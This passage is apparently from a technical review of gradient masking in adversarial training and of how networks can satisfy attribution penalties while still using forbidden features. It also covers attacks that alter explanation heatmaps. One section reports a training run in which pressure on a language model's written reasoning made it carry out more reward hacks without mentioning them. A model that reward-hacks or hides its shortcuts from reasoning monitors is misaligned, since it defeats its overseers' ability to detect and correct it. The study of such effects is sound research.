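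The approximation ratio for Inception v3 was 13% when two fixed networks supplied examples and 18% when three did, almost the ordinary network's 19%. Two gradient steps again worked better than a random step. The highest error from any transferred attack fell from 40.8% to 34.0% with two fixed networks and only slightly further, to 33.4%, with three. Tramèr and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to separating the attack from the network being trained rather than to the variety of examples.

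The network still wasn't robust to an attacker who could compute its gradients. Multi-step attacks that used those gradients caused about as much error as before. Training can't weaken a fixed set of attacks, but the set doesn't adapt to the network either, so a network can withstand all of it and remain vulnerable to changes that the other networks never produced. The equivalent precaution for an attribution penalty would be a measurement that the trained weights cannot distort, and it too would cover only the changes that someone thought to include.

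### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training often works for a while and then fails abruptly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with the plain one-step attack at ε = 8/255, classified 85.18% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.00% after a 50-step attack. Starting the training attack from a random point within the limit raised accuracy under the 50-step attack to 44.01%, and also lengthening the training attack's step to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. With a step of 16/255, it was 0.00% again.

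Wong and colleagues used exact verification on small networks trained to classify handwritten digits. They proved that a network trained with the randomized one-step attack classifies 96.8% of the images correctly under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. The figure for multi-step training was 96.7%. One-step training can therefore reach the robust solution, so gaming is possible under the general condition but not inevitable.

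Wong and colleagues suspected that the plain attack was too uniform. It moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by training with a multi-step attack that they forced to change every pixel by plus or minus ε. The network kept 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for normal multi-step training, which is strong evidence against the explanation. They also found that a shorter step of 7/255 with no randomness worked as well as the random start. In their view, the random start helps mainly by making the average change smaller, which makes a linear approximation more accurate. But it only postpones the problem to larger ε, since the randomized method also ended at 0% accuracy under attack at ε = 10/255.

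Their own explanation is a loss of local linearity. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point η within the limit:

E[ cos( ∇ₓL(x, y; θ), ∇ₓL(x + η, y; θ) ) ]

Alignment equals 1 if the loss is linear throughout the permitted region, in which case the one-step attack finds the best possible change. Within one epoch, or pass through the training data, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Accuracy under the one-step attack used in training rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, which made the model look more robust, but accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%.

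The same collapse occurred in a tiny network with one layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find the responsible filters in deep networks, so there they used GradAlign, which penalizes low alignment. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 and on a set of house-number photographs but made training about three times slower. GradAlign penalizes only changes in the gradient's direction, so a network cannot satisfy it just by shrinking its gradients.

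Researchers still disagree about what starts the collapse. In *ZeroGrad* (2021), Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues attribute it to pixels with very small derivatives, which the sign function turns into full-sized steps. Their training attack leaves those pixels unchanged. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the collapse as overfitting to a weak attack, and reports that it also happens with a one-step attack other than the fast gradient sign method.

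*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) found that one-step and multi-step attacks cause almost the same loss early in training but very different losses later. As the one-step attack takes a longer step, the loss rises steadily in a robust network but not in a masked one. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe a collapsed network, trained at ε = 8/255, that was still accurate when the attack took a step of 6/255 but whose accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting.

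Teymourian and colleagues also found a warning sign that takes little extra compute, because training already computes the two gradients it compares, one for the attack and one for the weight update. The cosine similarity between these gradients, both taken with respect to the input, began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under the two attacks visibly diverged.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of the weights. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while 69% to 77% of the robustness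 disappeared. The training loss therefore does little to prevent or encourage the collapse, which fits the fact that no single update is directed at weakening the attack.

Pan argues that random noise in training moves the weights in such directions and nothing pulls them back. This explanation fits best for a modified one-step method, where resetting the weights to their running average rescued training. With the plain one-step attack, the average eventually drifted too. Pan attributes that drift to a persistent bias, so noise alone cannot explain it.

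Pan's method penalizes the difference between the network's outputs for the original and the attacked image. Pan warns against measuring that difference from the attack's random starting point instead of the original image, because the penalty would reward the network for flattening the gradient the attack uses. This is another instance of the general condition, but the evidence for it is mixed. One run that measured the difference from the random starting point still reached 49.85% robust accuracy, close to the recommended method's average of 50.45%.

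### Collapse onto an easy feature

The experiment with most bearing on hidden feature use is in Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern v(y) for each class y and a strength β:

x̃ = x + β · v(y)

The pattern reveals the class, much as a hospital's metal marker might reveal a diagnosis. They then trained networks with the one-step attack. When β was much smaller than ε, the networks did not use the pattern. When β was much larger, the pattern alone was enough for robust classification. When the two were about equal, training collapsed and accuracy under a multi-step attack fell to zero, even at values of ε where training on the original images had been stable.

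To find out what the networks were using, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them on images with the right patterns, with no patterns, and with the patterns of other classes. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, a network trained with a multi-step attack used both the pattern and the original image content. The network trained with the one-step attack also used both until about the eighth epoch, when it collapsed and began to rely on the pattern alone, as a network with no adversarial training does. They call the collapse a learning shortcut by which the network avoids robust features that are hard to learn. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to backdoors, hidden triggers that control a network's output, and report patterns in collapsed networks that work as triggers for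 particular classes.

Here, a gradient-based training method stopped discouraging a dependence just as the dependence became complete. Unlike in attribution regularization, nobody had marked the pattern as forbidden, and the one-step attack covers the whole image rather than one feature. The dependence was also not hard to find, since swapping the patterns revealed it without any gradient.

### Masking in multi-step training

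More steps make an attack harder to weaken, but a network in training can still weaken any attack that uses its gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with a two-step attack also collapsed at larger values of ε. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found gradient masking in training with a ten-step attack.

TRADES is a popular form of adversarial training with two terms in its loss. The first is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The second, with weight β (unrelated to the pattern strength above), measures how far the output probabilities for the attacked image diverge from those for the unaltered one. The attack tries to increase this divergence and training tries to reduce it. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of the runs ended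 like this:

| Accuracy | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| Ten-step gradient attack | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The network from the unstable run was more robust than the other under the ten-step attack, but about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack searches at random and should do worse than an attack that uses the gradient, so its success against the unstable network is strong evidence of masking.

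Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy under the gradient attack exceeded accuracy under Square Attack by at least 8 percentage points. With a batch size of 256, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none at β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes, only one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none were at the higher values. A heavier penalty on the divergence (higher β) therefore made masking rarer, which is evidence against the idea that more pressure on a measurement always leads to more gaming.

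They still suspect the divergence term, because it compares two outputs of the same network rather than the attacked image's output with the correct label. When one run became unstable, this term's weight gradient spiked repeatedly while the cross-entropy's stayed fairly steady. For a time, the network even classified attacked training images more accurately than unaltered ones. These observations show when the trouble starts but do not establish its cause.

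Some unstable runs recovered without intervention, typically after a large weight update that briefly lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding noise to ten batches of images whenever a check showed that the attack was no longer converging. In the seeds that had been unstable, the average gap between the ten-step attack and AutoAttack shrank from 14.7 to 4.5 percentage points, about the same as in regular runs.

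## How a model can satisfy an attribution penalty and keep using the feature

Adversarial training uses a network's gradient to find damaging inputs, while attribution regularization puts the gradient itself into the training loss. Much of the later work on attribution regularization builds on *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017). One of the paper's motivating cases was a model for prioritizing pneumonia patients, which had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. The training data did show this pattern, but only because hospitals had given patients with asthma better care, so more data from the same hospitals would not have corrected the model.

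### The loss and its three terms

A person first marks the features that should not matter. The marks form a table A, where A(n,d) is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant to training example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₖ y(n,k) · log p(n,k) + λ₁ · Σₙ Σ_d [ A(n,d) · ∂/∂x(n,d) Σₖ log p(n,k) ]² + λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here p(n,k) is the probability the network gives to class k on example n, y(n,k) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the θᵢ are the network's weights.

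Ross and colleagues call the first term, the ordinary cross-entropy, "right answers". The second term, "right reasons", takes the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to each marked feature, squares it and adds up the results. This term is zero if no features are marked. If every feature is marked, it penalizes the whole input gradient, a technique for improving generalization that dates back to 1992. The third term keeps the weights small, which also makes the network's output vary more smoothly, and the success of the second term depends on that smoothness.

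The loss shrinks gradients on irrelevant features and does not constrain those on relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose this because the gradient on a relevant feature should often be small when an input is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. Their reasoning implies that a feature can matter even when its gradient is small.

The usual way to set λ₁ is to pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but those data normally contain the same misleading feature, so this method favors models that use it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are of similar size, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. They also considered altering the marked features during training and checking whether the output changed. They preferred gradients because gradients don't require rules about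 what counts as a sensible change in each domain. However, the gradient penalty never tests the effect of a change of any definite size.

### Which gradient the penalty measures

The sum over classes inside the second term includes the log probabilities of wrong answers, which makes a large difference when the network is confident. Suppose there are two classes and the first is correct. Let z be its logit minus the other class's logit, so that its probability is p = sigmoid(z). The table shows three quantities that a penalty might use.

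| Quantity | Its input gradient | As p approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | p(1 − p) · ∇z | Vanishes |
| Log probability of the correct class, log p | (1 − p) · ∇z | Vanishes |
| Summed log probabilities, log p + log(1 − p) | (1 − 2p) · ∇z | Approaches −∇z |

In the earlier saturated example, where z = 20s, the first two gradients at s = 1 are both about 0.00000004. The third is almost exactly −20, so a penalty on the summed log probabilities would have detected that dependence. The same holds with more classes. When a network is nearly certain of one of K classes, the gradient of the sum is about K times the difference between the average logit's gradient and the predicted class's logit gradient.

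Penalizing only the slope of log p with respect to s can increase the model's dependence on the forbidden feature. Let z = ks, so that k is the weight on that feature. At s = 1, the penalized slope is 0.033 for k = 5 and 0.00000004 for k = 20. Making the model four times as sensitive to s cuts the slope by a factor of about 800,000, and also lowers the cross-entropy. The penalty pushes k toward zero only while k is below about 1.28, and pushes k up once it is above that value.

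Ross and colleagues nevertheless found the summed version only slightly more stable than a version that used the predicted class alone. Their networks apparently did not escape the penalty by becoming overconfident, or not often enough to spoil the results. This may be because networks usually start training with small weights, where even the weaker penalty pushes in the right direction.

The summed version also misses feature use at the decision boundary. The factor 1 − 2p is zero there because p is one half, even though this is where the probability itself responds most strongly to the input. A network can avoid the penalty this way on many training examples only if its predicted probabilities for them are near one half, which the cross-entropy discourages.

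Later descriptions of the method sometimes blur these differences. Erion and colleagues write the penalty with the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which vanishes when a network is confident in the correct answer. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) object in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that the original penalty still suffers from saturation and may miss relevant features. The summed version still works when only the softmax saturates, but it fails when the logits saturate because ∇z is then zero.

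### The decoy experiments

Ross and colleagues tested their loss on data with planted shortcuts, using a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units. To make Decoy MNIST, they put a gray square in a randomly chosen corner of each handwritten digit. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so the shade revealed the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of training images correctly but only 55% of test images. With the penalty on the square's pixels, test accuracy rose to 96%, matching the same network's accuracy on ordinary digits.

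Another dataset joined the measurements of a flower to those of a breast tumor, so that either set could predict the class. An unpenalized network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the four flower measurements were removed from the test data. A network penalized on those four measurements had almost exactly the same accuracy with and without them. These figures are averages over 350 random splits of the data.

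The third dataset consisted of artificial 5 by 5 pixel images in four colors, and two rules separated its classes equally well. In one class, the four corners were the same color and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colors. In the other class, neither was true. Unpenalized networks always learned the corner rule. Penalizing the corners made the network switch to the top-row rule if about 1,000 training examples, or 5% of the data, were annotated. Only 50 annotated examples were needed when every training batch included annotated examples.

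The tests with gray squares and flower measurements changed or removed the misleading feature, so they directly measured how much the networks depended on it. In both, the penalty restored nearly all the test accuracy lost to that feature. This is good evidence that a gradient penalty can work as intended, and a theory of how networks evade such penalties has to be consistent with it.

### A zero penalty with full dependence

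The penalty can also reach zero without removing any dependence. Consider a feature s that takes only the values −1 and 1 in the training data, such as the absence or presence of a metal marker, or a yes-or-no entry for asthma. Suppose the model uses it through the function

h(s) = (3s − s³) / 2

whose slope is 1.5 · (1 − s²).

| s | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output h(s) | −1 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
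| Slope | 0 | 1.13 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 0 |

The slope is zero at both values of s that occur in training, so a penalty on the slope is also zero, even though switching s from −1 to 1 changes the output by 2.

Suppose that z = 10 · h(s) and that s always matches the correct class. The correct class then has a probability of 0.99995 on every training example, and the cross-entropy is about 0.00005. The "right reasons" term in the loss of Ross and colleagues is exactly zero, even though it sums over classes, because the logits are flat here. A model with z = 10s gives the same probabilities on every training example and responds in the same way when someone switches the marker. But its penalized slope is about −10, so with λ₁ = 1,000 its penalty is about 100,000 per example. The loss therefore strongly favors the first model, although both depend on the marker to the same extent.

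By the mean value theorem, a smooth function that rises by 2 over a distance of 2 must have a slope of exactly 1 at some point in between. Here the slope is 1 at s = ±0.58 and peaks at 1.5 when s = 0. Training can move the slope but cannot remove it while the output still changes. No training example has a value of s between −1 and 1, so the penalty never measures the slope there.

An ordinary network can do the same thing with two ReLU units:

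ReLU(2s + 1) − ReLU(2s − 1) − 1

This function also equals −1 at s = −1 and 1 at s = 1. It has a slope of 2 between −0.5 and 0.5 and is flat beyond those points, so even moderate noise around the training values would not reveal the dependence. At s = 1 both units are active, and their slopes of 2 and −2 cancel, so the penalty is zero even though both units still respond to s.

With more values in the training data, the function has to be flat at each value and rise between them, like a staircase. If the data contain n + 1 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, connected by scaled copies of the cubic, the slope still peaks at 1.5, but the curvature (how fast the slope changes) peaks at 3n. That peak is 3 for a yes-or-no feature, 27 for ten shades of gray and 600 for a feature with 201 values. Yes-or-no features are therefore the easiest to keep using under a gradient penalty, while a finely graded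 feature requires a function whose slope changes very quickly.

### Why smoothness decides whether the penalty works

If the slope with respect to s is zero at a training input, and the curvature in that direction never exceeds M, then shifting s by a distance D changes the output by at most

M · D² / 2

With M = 0.1 and D = 2, the limit is 0.2, so a gradient penalty on a model this smooth removes most of the dependence. With M = 3, as in the cubic, the limit is 6, which rules out very little.

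Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, approach the same issue through Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process starts with a probability distribution over functions and updates it to fit the data. Heo and colleagues consider two features, of which the second is the forbidden one. They assume that the outputs at two inputs x and x̃ have the correlation

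k(x, x̃) = exp( −(x₁ − x̃₁)² / 2ℓ₁² − (x₂ − x̃₂)² / 2ℓ₂² )

The length scales ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ set how far an input must move before the output can change much, so longer length scales mean smoother functions. Heo and colleagues treat them as unknown and give 1/ℓ² a gamma distribution with mean α/β. They then add an artificial observation at every training point that the slope in the second feature is exactly zero. A Gaussian process can condition on these observations because differentiation is a linear operation. This corresponds to training that has perfectly satisfied a gradient penalty.

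Their Theorem 1 gives a lower limit on how much the output still changes when the forbidden feature moves by δ:

f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ (2δα/β) · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

The symbol Θ means "of the order of". The limit is proportional to α/β, so making the function insensitive to the forbidden feature requires a very small α/β, which means assuming very smooth functions from the start. Assigning a long length scale to the forbidden feature alone would avoid this, but Heo and colleagues point out that neural networks have no separate length-scale setting for each feature. In practice, people can only smooth the whole network, for example by penalizing its weights, and that also weakens its response to features it should use.

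The theorem is better as an argument about direction than as a usable bound. Its proof assumes that δ is much smaller than the distance to any training point, so it does not directly cover switching a marker on a training image. The Θ term omits constants that depend on the training labels and could have either sign. The proof also averages over the length scales while holding fixed a set of coefficients that depends on them. The M · D² / 2 limit needs none of these assumptions, but it shows only that smoothness is sufficient, so a jagged model may or may not depend on the feature.

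Heo and colleagues also tried this on a three-layer network trained to classify points in a plane by their horizontal position and ignore their height. With a gradient penalty on height and no penalty on the weights, the decision boundary ran almost vertically at every training point but curved elsewhere, so height still affected the classification. Ordinary training had produced the same mismatch that the cubic illustrates in one dimension. When they also put a strong penalty on the weights, the boundary became straight.

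In an appendix, they extend the argument to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and zero gradients on the forbidden features at the training points. They bound how much the output can change when those features change, and the bound grows with the size of the feature change and the square of the weights. The change in output depends on units switching on or off along the way, as in the two-unit example above.

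### Expected gradients as a penalty

If the penalty fails because it covers only the training points, an obvious remedy is to cover the points between them too. Integrated gradients does this, but computing it at every training step is slow. Hesse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training took thirty times as long. The choice of baseline also causes problems, since an all-black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero.

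Erion and colleagues proposed expected gradients to solve both problems. Instead of one baseline, the method uses randomly chosen training examples x′, and instead of the whole path from x′ to x, it uses random points on it:

EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ], with α drawn evenly between 0 and 1

The scores add up to the difference between the output at x and the average output over the training data. Erion and colleagues estimate the expectation with a single random draw per example at each step and rely on the many training steps to average out the noise. This adds only one gradient computation per step.

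In the cubic example, suppose half the training examples have s = −1 and half have s = 1. The expected gradient at s = 1 is h(1) minus the average output, which is 1 − 0 = 1, while the plain gradient is 0. The expected gradient is zero at both training values only if h(1) and h(−1) both equal their average, and therefore each other. A model with only one feature therefore can't bring this penalty to zero and still give different outputs for the two values.

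The guarantee is weaker for real inputs, which have many features. The scores of all the features must add up to the change in output, but one feature's score need not equal the effect of switching that feature alone.

Hesse and colleagues also object to using a single draw. They show that expected gradients with one reference example loses the additive property, and no longer guarantees a nonzero score when the input differs from the baseline in only one feature and that difference changes the output. In the cubic example, a draw with x′ = 1 gives zero, and a draw with x′ = −1 gives 12α(1 − α), which ranges from 0 to 3. A single draw is therefore a poor explanation of a single prediction, but it may still be a good penalty, because the squared draws average 2.4, more than the square of the true score, and this average can be zero only if the slope is zero along the whole path.

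Experiments have not shown which penalty is better. Erion and colleagues found that a penalty based on knowledge of related genes improved predictions of drug response when applied to expected gradients, but not when applied to plain gradients. Heo and colleagues, on a harder decoy dataset of their own, found that penalizing integrated gradients gave 26.7% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for plain gradients. This is the opposite of what the saturation argument predicts, and they do not explain it.

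### The parallel with one-step adversarial training

The cubic plays the same role here as the degenerate minimum in one-step adversarial training, and the other parts of the two methods also match.

| | One-step adversarial training | Attribution regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Low loss after every permitted change | Same output after a realistic change to the marked feature |
| Quantity in the training loss | Loss after one gradient step | Squared gradient on the marked feature at the training inputs |
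| How the weights can distort it | By turning the gradient away from harmful changes | By flattening the function at the training inputs |
| Result if they do | Low training loss, but stronger attacks succeed | No penalty, but switching the feature changes the output |

The kinds of masking differ, though. A network can defeat a one-step attack with a large gradient that points the wrong way, but an attribution penalty depends only on the gradient's size. Defensive distillation is a closer match in this respect because it shrank the gradients.

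The two fields have also used the same penalty. In the thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) marked every feature as irrelevant and used the resulting gradient penalty as a defense against adversarial examples. Ross reported robustness comparable to or better than the robustness from adversarial training. The accuracy tests used the fast gradient sign method and a targeted version of it, and masked gradients can stop both kinds of attack. But the defense also held up against black-box attacks, which do not need the defended network's gradients, so masking is unlikely to explain the whole result.

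### Loophole, leftover dependence and learned concealment

Saying that a network "hides" its use of a feature from an attribution penalty can mean any of three things: the penalty has a loophole, training leaves some dependence on the feature, or the penalty causes the network to mask a dependence that attributions would otherwise have revealed. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

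The cubic and the two-unit network prove that a loophole exists. But both are functions written by hand, so they don't show how often training produces anything similar.

There is reasonable evidence that training sometimes leaves a model dependent on the penalized feature. Heo and colleagues' curved-boundary demonstration is the clearest case. Their harder decoy dataset, in which the decoy fills half the image, is more ambiguous. After training with a gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, yet when the decoy pointed to the wrong digit, accuracy fell well short of the 96.9% that a better method achieved. But the gradient on the genuine digit was only about four times larger than on the decoy, so the penalty had weakened the network's response to both. Some of the errors probably come from this excessive smoothing rather than the decoy. On an earlier, easier version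 of the dataset, Heo and colleagues found that all the methods they compared worked equally well.

To show that a penalty teaches a network to hide its use of a feature, a study would have to compare networks trained with and without the penalty. It would have to find that the penalty lowers the gradient on the forbidden feature while switching that feature still changes the output about as much as before. None of these studies reports such a result. Heo and colleagues compare their curved boundary with smoother and more robust fits, which does not show whether the penalty removed most of the network's dependence on height or only moved it away from the training points.

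The experiment with colored pixels even counts against learned concealment. Each pixel had one of only four colors, so a network could in principle have kept its output flat around each color and changed it only in between. Ross and colleagues then penalized the features behind both rules, which left the network no permitted way to be accurate. A network that had learned to conceal its use of either rule would have stayed accurate, but theirs did no better than guessing. The test is not decisive, because they had raised λ₁ to a million, and they warn that such a large penalty may make the accuracy figure misleading.

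Concealment might be uncommon because it is plausibly harder to learn than dropping the feature. Reducing the weights on a forbidden feature lowers the penalty immediately, and if another feature predicts the class equally well, the network can switch to it with little loss of accuracy. To conceal the feature instead, several units must change together so that the function is flat at the training points but still rises between them. This argument is weakest when the forbidden feature is the only good predictor, because removing it then reduces accuracy.

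### Training that acts on written reasoning

Language models provide better evidence that training can separate a measurement from the behavior behind it. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for reward hacking, such as passing a programming test by a trick instead of solving the problem. To estimate what happens when training acts on the reasoning itself, Google analyzed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, and the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

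Over the same period, solution features that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common, so the model was probably not taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the frequency of hacking mentions stayed about the same.

The attribution studies lack a comparison like that second run. It makes the pressure on the reasoning the likely cause of the drop in open discussion, although there were only two runs, and the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end of training. The drop could also occur without any intention to deceive, because if training penalizes answers whose reasoning mentions a shortcut, answers that take the shortcut without mentioning it become relatively more common.

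Written reasoning is also easier to separate from behavior than a gradient is. A language model can use a shortcut without mentioning it anywhere in its reasoning. In contrast, the input gradients along a path between two inputs determine how much the output changes. If switching a marker changes a diagnosis, the gradient must be large enough somewhere between the two images to account for the change, and measuring it at the right point will detect this.

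## How curvature makes gradients unreliable guides

If a model depends on a feature but its gradients at the training points do not reflect this, its function must curve between those points. A Taylor expansion gives the minimum curvature required.

### The least curvature that can hide a dependence

Start at an input x and move a distance r in a fixed direction. For a function f that has second derivatives everywhere,

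f(end) = f(x) + r · f′ + (r² / 2) · f″

Here f′ is the slope at x in the direction of travel, and f″ is the second derivative in that direction at some point on the way. If the slope at x is zero and the output still changes by D, the middle term disappears and f″ must have the size

2D / r²

The curvature therefore reaches at least 2D/r² somewhere between the two inputs, where D is the change in output and r is the distance between the inputs. This is a rearrangement of the earlier limit, M · D² / 2, in which D stood for the distance. If a penalty has reduced the slope to a small value g rather than to zero, the minimum drops slightly to 2(D − g·r)/r².

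In the cubic example, the output changes by 2 over a distance of 2, so the curvature must reach at least 1. The cubic also levels off at the far end, which raises this minimum to 4D/r², or 2. Two parabolas joined at s = 0 would need a curvature of only 2, while the cubic's curvature peaks at 3.

Distance matters a lot because the formula squares it. Suppose that switching a marker moves 400 pixels from 0 to 1 and changes a logit by 10. The distance is √400 = 20, so a curvature of 0.05 is enough. If a single pixel produced the same change in the logit, the curvature would have to be 20. A marker that covers many pixels is therefore easier to hide from a gradient penalty than a single pixel with the same effect.

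ReLU networks need a different version of this argument because they are piecewise linear. Within each piece, the gradient is constant and the second derivative is zero. The gradient changes only at the kinks, where a unit switches on or off and the second derivative does not exist. The slope must still reach at least D/r somewhere, so the jumps on the way there must add up to at least D/r. In the two-unit network from the previous section, D/r is 1 and the slope jumps by 2 at each kink.

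### Changing an explanation without changing the output

Curvature also allows a tiny change in an image to produce a very different heatmap. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) devised three attacks that do this without changing the predicted class. One lowers the scores of the most important pixels, another moves the heatmap's center of mass as far as possible, and the third concentrates the scores in a region the attacker chooses. Each attack takes up to 300 small steps and keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. On 512 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, these changes could greatly alter gradient maps and integrated gradients.

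These attacks preserve only the predicted class, so the probabilities may shift. Dombrowski and colleagues set themselves a harder task in 2019. They wanted the whole output to stay nearly constant and the explanation to match a target map hᵗ of their choice. Writing g for the network's output and h for its explanation, they searched for an altered image x′ by gradient descent on

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

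The first term pulls the explanation toward the target, the second keeps the output where it was, and γ sets the balance between them.

They tested six explanation methods, including plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, on VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For each method they ran the attack on 100 randomly selected images, each with a target map taken from another random image. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals, but their explanations closely resembled the targets. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other network designs.

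Integrated gradients failed here even though they satisfy completeness. Completeness determines the sum of the scores, so the sum barely changes if the output barely changes, but it does not determine how the sum is divided among the pixels.

Both teams had to get around a form of gradient masking. To change an explanation, an attacker needs its derivative with respect to the input. For a gradient map, this is the second derivative of the output, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. A naive attack would make no progress, and the explanation would look impossible to manipulate. The researchers therefore used the same remedy that broke many masked defenses. They computed the attack on a copy of the network that replaced ReLU with a smooth function, softplus, and then tested the altered images on the original network.

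### Level surfaces and the direction of the gradient

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attack's success geometrically. All inputs for which the network g gives the same output form a level surface, much as points at one altitude form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. Dividing the gradient by its length gives the unit normal, n = ∇g/‖∇g‖, which preserves the pixels' relative importance but not the gradient's overall size. An attacker who changes the input while keeping the output constant moves along the surface, and the heatmap changes as the normal turns.

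The principal curvatures of a surface measure how fast the normal turns per unit of distance in different directions. For a sphere of radius R, they all equal 1/R. With only two features, the level surface is a curve. If it is a circle of radius 0.1, moving about 0.16 along it turns the normal by 90 degrees, enough to change an explanation from "only the first feature matters" to "only the second feature matters". The geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest path within the surface. On a folded surface, this can be much longer than the straight line between them, so even two nearly identical images can be separated by a large geodesic distance.

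Their Theorem 1 combines these quantities for a network with softplus units:

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

Here p and p₀ are two nearby inputs on the same level surface, d is the geodesic distance between them, and λ_max is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value in that neighborhood. The constant C depends on the network's weights, and β comes from the softplus function:

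softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

Softplus resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. Its slope rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its second derivative peaks at β/4 when z = 0. Increasing β sharpens the corner, and as β approaches infinity, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound becomes infinite. With the weights held fixed, lowering β from 100 to 1 divides the bound by 100.

That condition on the weights matters because rescaling them can exactly cancel a change of β from 10 to 1. If the first layer's weights and the biases of all but the last layer are multiplied by ten, and the last layer's weights are divided by ten, the network computes the same function as before, with the same curvature. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. They found that networks trained with different values of β had weights of similar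 size, so training had not cancelled the change in this way.

Theorem 1 is of limited help with hidden dependence because it bounds the gradient's direction but not its length. For example, dividing a model's output by 1,000 makes every gradient 1,000 times smaller without changing any normal. The theorem also assumes that the gradient's length never falls below some positive number c. In the proof, C is proportional to 1/c, so the bound weakens as the gradient shrinks and doesn't apply where the gradient is zero, as it is at both training values in the cubic example.

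The 2020 paper removes both restrictions with a simpler bound. It uses the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the output with respect to pairs of features. If the Hessian's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) never exceeds H along a path of length L, then

‖∇g(x) − ∇g(x′)‖ ≤ H · L

The limit on how much the gradient can change applies to both its length and its direction, and the output may change as the input moves away from x. If the gradient is zero at x, its length at any other point is at most H times that point's distance from x. Integrating this limit along the path from x gives the Taylor bound.

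Both results concern a fixed model and a changed input. Neither bound limits how much someone can change the gradient at the same input by retraining or editing the model.

### Smoothing the explanation

If sharp corners make explanations unstable, one remedy is to round them off only while computing the explanation, which Dombrowski and colleagues call β-smoothing. The original ReLU network still makes the prediction, but the explanation comes from a copy with softplus units and a small β, typically about 1. As they lowered β, the heatmap of a manipulated image returned to that of the original. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, but such attacks were much less successful.

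SmoothGrad had a similar effect. For a single-layer network, the 2019 paper proves that β-smoothing is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular noise distribution and unlimited samples. For deeper networks, the researchers observed only that the maps look alike. β-smoothing takes one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad usually takes 10 to 50.

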